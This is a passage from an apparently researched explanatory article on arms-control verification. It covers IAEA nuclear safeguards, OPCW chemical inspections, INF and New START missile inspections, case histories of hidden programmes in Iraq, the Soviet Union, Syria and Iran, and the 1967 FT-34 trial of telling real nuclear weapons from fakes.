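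The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered container when they open one. If they recognised it only 80 per cent of the time, the chance of detection with 20 containers would fall from 68 to about 59 per cent. A thief could make the theft harder to detect by taking 80 grams from every container, which also adds up to 8 kg. Each container would then be only 5 per cent short, and a quick radiation check might not show it. Inspectors therefore make quick checks on many containers to find large losses and slower, more precise measurements on a few to find small ones.

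### Seals, cameras and short-notice visits

After measuring a container, inspectors can seal it so that they don't have to measure it again on the next visit. The simplest seals are single-use wire loops with unique markings, which inspectors check for tampering. Electronic seals monitor a loop of optical fibre and record every opening. Cameras cover the rest of the room. At reactors that refuel while running, radiation detectors can count the used fuel bundles as they come out.

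Much of this equipment can send encrypted data to the IAEA if the state agrees, including regular reports on its own condition, so staff in Vienna can find out about a fault or tampering before the next visit. Inspectors then need to travel less, but they still have to go when something goes wrong. A broken seal or a gap in the video doesn't prove that anyone took material, so inspectors have to measure it again to find out.

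According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA had nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025 and verified more than 24,000 seals. It also collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

The standard agreement requires the IAEA to give at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and at least a week's notice elsewhere. The IAEA may make some visits unannounced. At certain plants, operators file production data in an electronic "mailbox" almost in real time, and inspectors may arrive at short notice to check it. Operators must report their figures before they know whether inspectors will come, so they cannot tailor their records to an inspection.

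States keep several controls over IAEA inspections. They can object to individual inspectors before the IAEA assigns them. Routine inspectors have access only to agreed points in a plant and to the relevant records. The standard agreement also limits their time, which for a reactor is capped at 50 inspector-days a year.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

A secret plant with its own uranium would not cause a discrepancy in these accounts. The IAEA therefore also looks at a country's nuclear activities as a whole, using the fuller declarations and wider access that the Additional Protocol provides.

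A state with a protocol in force must also declare its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Analysts can check whether the declarations are consistent. For example, if a factory makes far more centrifuge parts than the country's declared enrichment plant could use, they can ask where the rest went.

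Inspectors may visit any place on a nuclear site to check for undeclared material. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours is enough if they are already on the site for an inspection. They can also go to other places to resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it. They must give their reasons in writing, and managed access applies if the host requests it.

One of inspectors' most useful techniques is to wipe surfaces with clean cotton and look for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. These particles can reveal past work with nuclear material long after the material is gone. They can also lead to a false accusation if an inspector carries them in from another plant. Inspectors therefore usually work in pairs, with only one touching the cotton, and may first wipe their own hands and clothes as a comparison sample.

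The protocol limits inspectors' access. It forbids the IAEA to check a state's additional declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Sampling air, water or soil across a wide area might help to find a secret plant, but it needs approval from the Board of Governors. Inspectors use the wider access sparingly. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 183 visits under this access that year among 3,011 verifications in the field, or about 6 per cent.

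### The IAEA's record

The amount of fieldwork has hardly changed since. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations in 2025, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. That averages about two visits per place, though inspectors go to some far more often than others. In 2023, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, Nuclear Engineering International reports. If there are 350 inspectors, as the headline of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* states, each would have averaged about 40 days. Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, expects their workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power, according to the IAEA.

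The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025. Its conclusions vary with how much it is allowed to see. For 75 states, it reached its strongest conclusion, that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. This requires the state to have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA to have found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material. Another 63 states have both agreements but were still being evaluated, according to a European Union statement. For these, and for 32 states without a protocol, the IAEA concluded only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use.

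The IAEA drew no conclusion for 11 states. These states have little or no nuclear material and signed an early version of an agreement that suspends most of the checks. The IAEA explains that the limits on its work there prevent it from reaching a conclusion, even though there may be nothing to find. The number fell from 15 a year earlier because four states accepted a newer version of the agreement.

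Even the strongest conclusion is a judgement that the evidence contains no sign of cheating. The IAEA describes its assurances as credible but not absolute, and it needs current access to give them. In January 2026 it told Iran that without declarations and access it would be unable to conclude that none of the country's declared nuclear material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026).

### Inspecting the chemical industry

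A nuclear reactor is hard to mistake for anything else, but thousands of ordinary factories use equipment that could make a chemical weapon, and many of their products are dangerous but have legitimate uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous and how useful they are.

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, namely weapons such as sarin and mustard gas and their immediate precursors. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, which can be used to make ballpoint ink or mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

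The declaration rules are stricter for more dangerous chemicals. A plant that makes Schedule 1 chemicals for research into protective equipment must declare any amount, while a Schedule 3 plant must declare only if it makes more than 30 tonnes of a listed chemical in a year. The convention also covers plants that make none of the listed chemicals but produce more than 200 tonnes of other organic chemicals, because a state might convert them to make weapons. The threshold is 30 tonnes for certain chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

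Governments collect these figures from companies and pass them to the OPCW. In Britain, the national authority contacts about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Civil servants and company staff therefore do much of the verification work before any inspector arrives.

The OPCW inspects Schedule 1 facilities regularly and Schedule 2 plants according to the risk it judges each to pose. It selects Schedule 3 and other plants partly at random, while spreading inspections across countries. For these last two groups combined, the yearly limit for each country is three inspections plus 5 per cent of the number of such plants it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 of these plants can receive up to eight inspections a year. One with 1,000 can receive up to 20, which is an average of one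 inspection per plant every 50 years.

This cap limits disruption to large chemical industries, but it also means that they have the smallest share of their plants inspected. If a government with 1,000 plants secretly used one of them to make a banned chemical, 20 random inspections would have only a 2 per cent chance of reaching it in a given year. The OPCW can raise that chance by more often selecting plants whose equipment would suit weapons production.

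The team gives 48 hours' notice at a Schedule 2 plant and five days at a Schedule 3 or other plant. After a briefing and a tour, inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration, looking above all for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. A visit lasts up to four days at a Schedule 2 plant and normally no more than one day at the others. An operator could clean a reaction vessel in five days, but would find it harder to falsify years of purchasing, production and waste records consistently.

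Inspectors can also take samples, which they usually analyse at the plant. A portable instrument separates the chemicals in a mixture, breaks up their molecules and compares the pattern of fragments with a reference library. The software can hide everything except matches with chemicals relevant to the convention, so the company does not have to reveal its other products. When investigating the suspected use of chemical weapons, the OPCW splits samples between at least two independent laboratories, so that an accusation does not depend on a single laboratory's results.

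Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, most of them at plants that made no scheduled chemicals.

### Watching weapons being destroyed

The OPCW's most complete record covers the destruction of chemical weapons. States declared 72,304 tonnes of these weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student conference. The United States destroyed the last of that stockpile in July 2023. By August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 3,518 inspections connected with chemical weapons, including visits to former production plants.

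Inspectors stayed at the large destruction plants while these were operating, so they didn't have to rely on a small sample. They checked incoming shells and containers against the declared inventory, watched the process directly and on camera, read the plant's instruments and could analyse samples to confirm what was inside. Destruction is also irreversible, since a shell that has gone through a furnace can't be refilled, whereas an inspector who finds a civilian plant in order today can't be sure it will still be in order next month.

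The British government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, delivered in November 2026) credits the convention with helping to rid the world of "entire declared stockpiles". The word "declared" matters because a state can destroy every weapon on its list and keep others that it left off. For example, the OPCW (2025) has no doubt that Syria's former government tried to mislead it about the extent of its programme.

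Inspection on this scale is cheap by military standards but depends on governments paying their share. Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the OPCW has a staff of about 500 and an annual budget of €83 million, and that a quarter of the budget, about €20 million, was missing in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) says the OPCW's director-general asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December.

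### Guarding a missile factory's gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspectors from each side had watched the other blow up, burn, crush or cut apart its own. The two countries then had to verify that neither was building new ones.

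This was difficult at Votkinsk, about 1,000 km east of Moscow. The factory there had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, and both left the factory in closed canisters. Satellite images could show a canister on a railway wagon but not which missile was inside.

The solution was to let up to 30 American inspectors at a time live beside the factory and watch its gate around the clock. Any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to stop so they could measure it and, if necessary, look inside. Up to eight times a year, they could have a missile canister opened. They also had an X-ray machine that could image part of a missile through its canister, enough to tell the two types apart without revealing the rest of the design. Soviet inspectors watched a rocket-motor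 plant at Magna, Utah, in the same way.

The arrangement lasted 13 years, until 2001. Its great advantage over occasional visits was that detection did not depend on inspectors arriving at the right time. A finished missile had to leave through a gate or break through the perimeter, which they could patrol. They also never had to enter the production halls, where they would have seen much more than the treaty required. But a team at Votkinsk could not detect a missile built somewhere else, and other sites received only short-notice visits, limited to 20 a year at first and eventually to ten.

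### Counting warheads under New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each. It had no permanent monitoring at factories and relied on a shared, constantly updated list of their forces. Every six months, the two governments exchanged data on these forces, including where they kept them. Between exchanges, they notified each other of changes, such as a missile leaving a factory or moving to a repair plant, sending more than 25,000 notifications in all.

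Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, a code that its owner had to declare and that inspectors could read on the spot. Without these codes, a state could have shown the same missile at two bases, or replaced a declared missile with an extra one and claimed that nothing had changed. If an inspector found a missile at a base where it was not listed, there had been either an error or a violation. The codes also made it possible to follow a missile from the factory to its destruction.

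Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. Up to eight could be Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots and test ranges, where inspectors checked non-deployed weapons or confirmed that the owner had eliminated or converted them.

In a Type One inspection at a missile base, the inspectors flew to an agreed airport and then named the base they wanted to see. The hosts had to stop moving missiles there. When the inspectors arrived at the base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors chose one missile only after receiving these numbers. The hosts opened its nose section, with covers over the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If the hosts claimed that one of these objects was not a warhead, the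 inspectors could use a radiation detector to check that it was not nuclear.

The inspectors looked at only one missile, but the hosts had already committed to a warhead count for every missile on the base. Suppose a country with 400 missiles hid one extra warhead on every fifth missile. It would gain 80 warheads, about 5 per cent of the treaty limit. Each random choice of missile would have a 20 per cent chance of exposing the cheating, and ten choices in a year would have an 89 per cent chance. If the country added warheads to only four missiles, the chance over ten choices would fall to about 10 per cent, but the country would gain almost nothing militarily. The inspections were therefore much more likely to find significant violations than small ones.

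The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many bombs or cruise missiles it could carry, so inspectors could confirm that a declared bomber was present and still learn little about how many weapons were available for it.

The US State Department counted 328 inspections by the two sides before visits stopped in March 2020. The full quota of 36 a year would come to 324 over nine years, so both governments used almost every inspection they were allowed. They evidently found the visits worthwhile, even in years when they agreed on little else.

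### How much a clean result proves

The number of inspections measures effort and shows that governments let inspectors in. Inspection reports show whether the items checked were as declared. Neither shows how many violations inspectors missed. If inspectors find nothing for ten years, governments may have obeyed the rules anyway, been deterred by the inspections, or cheated where inspectors didn't look.

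Random sampling does let inspectors estimate the maximum number of declared sites that are breaking the rules. Suppose that 5,000 chemical plants are open to inspection, and that inspectors visit 241 of them at random and find no violations. If they never overlook anything, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 60 of the 5,000 are breaking the rules. This would rule out widespread cheating at declared plants. But a state needs only one plant to make a chemical weapon, and about 60 could still be in violation.

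If inspectors visited 1,000 plants and again found nothing, the upper limit would fall to about 13. But to find a plant missing from the list, they would need a clue from another source, such as a satellite image, an unexplained purchase, a particle on a cotton cloth or a defector. They would also need the right to follow it up.

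## Violations that inspectors missed and inspections that states stopped

Inspectors have missed large violations because governments did not declare the sites, and governments have also stopped inspections that were working. Iraq, the Soviet Union, Syria and Iran hid weapons, material or nuclear work that they had promised to give up or declare. Russia openly refused to let American inspectors back in under New START.

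### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel of its research reactors. They entered only the buildings where Iraq had declared nuclear material, not neighbouring buildings. The IAEA had the power to demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, but had never used it to look for an undeclared site.

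Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium after Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981. It mainly used huge electromagnets to separate out the uranium-235, a technique from the American bomb project of the 1940s that other countries had long considered obsolete. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to make a single bomb from the highly enriched reactor fuel that inspectors were checking, using the months between their visits. Inspectors found all the fuel in place in November, and the American-led bombing in January 1991 ended the plan.

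After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to let the IAEA and a new UN commission go anywhere they wanted. An Iraqi defector told American officials about the electromagnets in Iraq's enrichment programme, and the United States gave the inspectors satellite images. In June 1991 guards near Fallujah refused to let a team into a military site. The inspectors photographed lorries taking the equipment away while the guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme the following month.

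The Additional Protocol was the main reform that followed. The IAEA's Board of Governors also confirmed in 1992 that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites and use information from governments, including intelligence. North Korea claimed to have separated plutonium only once, but the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested it had done so several times. In February 1993, the IAEA requested special inspections of two undeclared sites there. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the NPT.

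### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A member that suspected another of violating the ban could ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that developed anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the laboratory, but outsiders could not investigate, and some Western scientists found the official explanation plausible.

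The decisive information came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four institutes. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, but their hosts denied everything. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who had helped host the visitors, defected in 1992 and explained how the institutes had prepared for them. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been on a single day in April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

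President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits ended within a few years because the three countries could not agree on access to Russia's military laboratories. Members of the convention also began negotiating the verification protocol that failed in 2001.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The convention gave inspectors access to everything Syria declared. It also let any member request a challenge inspection anywhere in the country, but no member has ever requested one in any country.

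Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country by ship in June 2014. OPCW staff soon found gaps in the declaration. Some of their samples contained traces of nerve agents or their ingredients that Syria's account could not explain. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly, often after inspectors confronted it with new results. Over the next decade the OPCW raised 26 issues and settled seven. Meanwhile, chemical attacks continued. Sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and chlorine killed 43 in Douma a year later.

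The world learned of these attacks from residents and doctors, who filmed the victims. OPCW investigators considered Khan Shaykhun too dangerous to visit, so they interviewed witnesses abroad and analysed samples from the dead and injured. Inspectors already had samples from Syria's declared stockpile, and chemists found that the sarin from Khan Shaykhun had matching impurities. Syria's declaration, though incomplete, therefore helped to identify the attacker. In October 2017 a joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the Syrian government. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate within weeks.

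OPCW members responded in 2018 by letting the organisation itself name attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step got inspectors into the hidden sites. Access improved only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024 and the new authorities invited the OPCW to return. In 2025 the organisation said that more than 100 sites might have been used in the programme.

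### Iran from 2002 to 2025

Iran had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 2002 but no Additional Protocol. The rules it then followed did not require it to tell the IAEA about a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could build an enrichment plant in secret for years without breaking them.

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors went to Natanz in February 2003 and over the following months established that Iran had broken the rules by hiding nuclear work, including small-scale enrichment, for about 18 years. Iran refurbished a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples there, but they still found particles of highly enriched uranium. Further analysis suggested that most of the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment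 from Pakistan, as Iran claimed, so the sampling supported one Iranian statement after disproving another.

In February 2006 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, and Iran immediately stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had been following voluntarily. Later that year the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In 2009 the United States, Britain and France used intelligence to expose another secret enrichment plant, at Fordow.

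The 2015 nuclear agreement gave inspectors much more access in Iran. Iran applied the Additional Protocol again, let the IAEA monitor its centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, and accepted a procedure for settling disputes over access within 24 days. It also agreed not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67 per cent. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. Iran ended the additional monitoring in February 2021 and removed 27 cameras in 2022. Inspectors could still measure the declared uranium, but they could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran was making.

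The IAEA had also spent years asking Iran to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 its Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained them, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the attacks.

### Iran after the strikes

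Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025. It cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November 2025, but Iran has not let them into the bombed ones.

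Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, this contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten of the IAEA's 25 kg significant quantities. The Straits Times reports that the agency believes over 200 kg of the uranium is at one site, but nobody has been able to check. Inspectors have an estimate of the starting amount but cannot measure what remains, so they cannot calculate how much is missing.

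On 2 February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Later that month the IAEA reported that it did not know the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. A new war began on 28 February and further damaged nuclear facilities.

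For a few weeks in the summer, inspections seemed likely to resume. On 17 June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that declared an end to the war and allowed 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Under the terms listed in i24NEWS's *US releases 14-point US-Iran MoU for the first time*, Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, and the two sides agreed to settle what would happen to its enriched material. The baseline option was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. According to Tastan Sevinc (2026), IAEA head Rafael Grossi said inspectors would first have to reach the material, check the seals and confirm that no material was missing.

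Fighting resumed in July, and the 60-day deadline for a US-Iran peace deal passed on 17 August without a final agreement, according to Arab News' *Pakistan-brokered deadline for US-Iran peace deal expires with talks stalled*. On 9 September the IAEA Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action by the Council, so the Arms Control Association considers such action unlikely.

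Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other Iranian facility, according to a November IAEA document reported in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In the document, the IAEA proposed a gradual return to inspections and said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026)). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). By then the IAEA had been unable to check Iran's stockpile for more than 17 months, although it aims to detect a diversion within one month.

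Iran's ambassador in Vienna, quoted in Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, blamed the loss of continuity of knowledge on the bombing of facilities under safeguards. He has a point about the uranium, which inspectors were measuring until the strikes, but the gap in the centrifuge records is older and followed Iran's own decision in 2021. He also says the damage makes safe access impossible. That may be true of some tunnels and halls, but it does not explain why Iran has supplied no updated account of the material.

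### The end of New START

New START had a yearly quota of inspections and a joint commission to settle disputes. Either country could withdraw with three months' notice, but the treaty had no procedure for suspending participation.

The United States tried to resume inspections in August 2022, after the pandemic pause. Russia refused, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working on equal terms, and called off a meeting of the commission that November. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and the United States withheld its own data in response.

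Russia announced this breach itself. Afterwards, US satellites could still count silos and submarines, but the State Department said it could no longer determine whether Russia was keeping to the limit on deployed warheads.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 because it had already used its only permitted extension. In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported informal deal to respect the old limits for six months. Lewis objected that the deal had no verification or agreed definitions, so each side could decide for itself which weapons counted. He expected American submarines to start going to sea with more warheads, which Russia would be unable to count.

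### Talks on US–China site visits

The United States and China have never had a treaty that lets them inspect each other's nuclear forces. In October 2026 CNN reported that they were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) says the Trump administration was pressing for the visits, but Chinese representatives had raised the idea first, at meetings earlier in the year. Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites* adds that the talks covered American national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, and that the United States was also open to discussing test sites. The talks were informal and had produced no agreement.

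Such visits would not amount to verification, because China has not declared its weapons or accepted a limit on them. Mint cites an estimate of about 620 Chinese warheads, which a laboratory tour would neither confirm nor correct. Access to test sites could be more useful. Scientists could measure an agreed chemical explosion at Lop Nor, much as American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, and would then be better able to interpret the next doubtful signal. Access could not settle the dispute over June 2020, because the short-lived gases are long gone.

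### Who noticed first, and who ended access

| Case | Source of the first strong evidence | Decision that ended or limited access |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A defector and US intelligence, after a war had opened the country | Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998 |
| Soviet Union | A defector in 1989, ten years after a suspicious outbreak | Russia kept its military laboratories closed in the 1990s |
| Syria | Videos and witnesses for the attacks; OPCW staff for the false declaration | Russia vetoed the joint investigation in 2017 |
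| Iran | Exiles in 2002 and Western intelligence in 2009 | Iran reduced access in 2006, 2021 and 2025 |
| New START | Russia's own announcement | Russia refused inspections in 2022 and suspended participation in 2023 |

Four of the five cases involved hidden violations. In three of those, the first strong evidence came from defectors, exiles or intelligence agencies. Syria is a mixed case because OPCW staff found the gaps in its declaration themselves. Political decisions ended or limited access in all five cases, although the last such decision in Iran followed a military attack.

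Outside information helped only when inspectors could visit the suspected site. Inspectors visited Natanz within six months of a tip about it because Iran was still letting them in. American suspicions about Sverdlovsk, however, remained unresolved for a decade because the Biological Weapons Convention gave no one the right to inspect.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors can also show that a suspicion is wrong. UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and could not return for four years. By 2002 the American and British governments were claiming that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons programmes. That November the Security Council demanded that Iraq let inspectors enter any site without notice, and they went back with that right.

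The IAEA investigated two of the most important nuclear claims about Iraq. American officials said that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Inspectors examined the tubes and purchasing records and found that the tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets. The IAEA also found that documents supposedly showing that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries with basic errors. On 7 March 2003 it told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

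A separate UN team looking for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. It found that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range, and it supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. It found no stockpile of chemical or biological weapons, but its head, Hans Blix, still did not declare Iraq free of them. Iraq could not account for everything it had once made, partly because it had secretly destroyed weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records. Blix said he needed months to resolve the remaining questions. The inspectors left in March, and the invasion began days later.

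The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The inspectors had been right to reject the nuclear claims and to treat the missing records as a question instead of proof of hidden weapons. On these points they did better than the intelligence agencies, which had been so useful in 1991. Iraq was admitting the inspectors under threat of invasion, an advantage few inspectors have, but their findings did not stop the war.

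### Why these cases give no failure rate

*Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019) finds that treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons largely work and that serious outright violations are rare. The five cases here cannot contradict that finding or be used to calculate a failure rate, because they are well known for what went wrong.

Suppose 20 governments are tempted to cheat on a treaty. Fear of detection stops ten of them. Inspectors catch six of the other ten early, and four cheat undetected for years before a defector exposes them. Inspectors would have deterred half the governments and missed 40 per cent of the violations. But a history of famous failures would include only the last four cases, which would make it look as if inspectors had missed every violation.

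The true share of violations that inspectors missed could also be higher than 40 per cent. If two more governments cheated and nobody found out, inspectors would have missed six violations out of 12. For a real treaty, nobody knows how many governments have been deterred by inspections or how many violations remain undiscovered.

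## Trial inspections: how much access inspectors need

Organisers of trial inspections can count what the inspectors miss. They can also give some teams more access than others and compare the results. The United States ran the most thorough experiment of this kind in 1967, when it asked inspectors to tell real nuclear weapons from fakes.

### Real and fake bombs

In 1965 American diplomats proposed that both superpowers destroy some of their nuclear weapons in front of observers. The United States would transfer 60,000 kg of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000 kg. Soviet inspectors would have to see enough to believe the weapons were real, but not enough to learn how they worked. The Defense Department and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency already had a joint programme for testing such ideas. It culminated in an experiment called Field Test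 34 (FT-34), according to FAS's *Project CLOUD GAP*, a collection of declassified records.

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes a trial in which 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes passed through four American weapons plants over four months. The 26 inspectors, nearly all serving officers with some experience of nuclear weapons or chemistry, worked mostly in teams of two or four. They examined each weapon before it was dismantled and the resulting materials afterwards, but did not watch the dismantling. For each weapon, the teams had one of four levels of access and had to judge whether it was real or fake.

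| What inspectors could do | Real weapons called real | Fakes called fake | Classified items revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and weigh the outside | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Also look through access doors and use Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| Also take photographs and identify radioactive materials | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| Also study X-ray images | 95% | 62% | 112 |

The last column covers the whole process, including tours of the plants, and counts some secrets more than once.

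At the lowest level of access, the inspectors were practically guessing. Their instructions were to call a weapon real unless they had a reason not to, so they accepted most of the real weapons and nearly all the fakes. They were right 48 per cent of the time. A team that called everything real would have been right 56 per cent of the time, because 40 of the 72 weapons were real. With X-rays, the inspectors were right 80 per cent of the time, but they saw more than three times as many secrets and still accepted over a third of the fakes.

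Some of these failures were intentional, because the organisers had built one fake, a training warhead from the Hawk anti-aircraft missile, to pass at every level. After the field test, they gave five teams of laboratory specialists a paper exercise that added a further level, complete access to the dismantling, at which the specialists identified every weapon correctly. But when experts scored how useful the information would be to a foreign country, they gave complete access more than four times the score of X-rays.

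Inspectors also learned secrets without opening a weapon. They worked out the dimensions of some nuclear cores from empty shipping containers, and the frequency of one weapon's radar fuze from the length of an antenna on its surface. One team collected a speck of radioactive material from a work area, and its analysis revealed classified information. The agency calculated that a specially built plant, with masked weapon surfaces and blended uranium, could cut the number of secrets revealed at the lowest level of access to one. But inspectors with so little access still could not have recognised a fake.

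The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons plants, had doubted the value of the test from the start. In a 1967 memo, *Project Cloud Gap*, its staff argued that nobody could be certain a weapon was real without setting it off. They also thought certainty was unnecessary, because it didn't matter whether the uranium had come from real weapons as long as the agreed amount went to peaceful uses. On this view, inspectors mainly needed to measure the uranium correctly, but in FT-34 they were easy to deceive about that too.

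### Rigged laboratories

Plant technicians secretly tampered with the laboratory tests of uranium and plutonium. For example, they altered a mass spectrometer's readings by remote control or made it measure a hidden sample instead of the one the inspectors had inserted. They interfered with 187 of the 504 operations on samples, and the inspectors caught seven of those, or about 4 per cent.

Most of the detections were due to luck. Some rigged equipment broke down, and one technician who didn't know about the deception mentioned in front of inspectors that somebody had changed a part overnight. Three professional scientists then repeated some of the tests. They worked more slowly and carefully than the officers, but detected none of the 12 deceptions they faced.

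Specialists concluded that a host could make uranium appear to contain about 5 per cent more uranium-235 than it did. In a transfer of 60,000 kg, this would hide a shortfall of nearly 3,000 kg, more than 100 times the IAEA's significant quantity. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended that inspectors analyse samples only in a laboratory they fully controlled.

FT-34 was an unusually demanding test because the hosts tried to deceive the inspectors, but they otherwise cooperated and did not harass the inspectors or try to conceal secret design features. The inspectors were also Americans whose ten days of training covered American weapon designs. Soviet inspectors would have started with less knowledge of the weapons and faced a host with more to hide.

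### Practice at vaccine and drug plants

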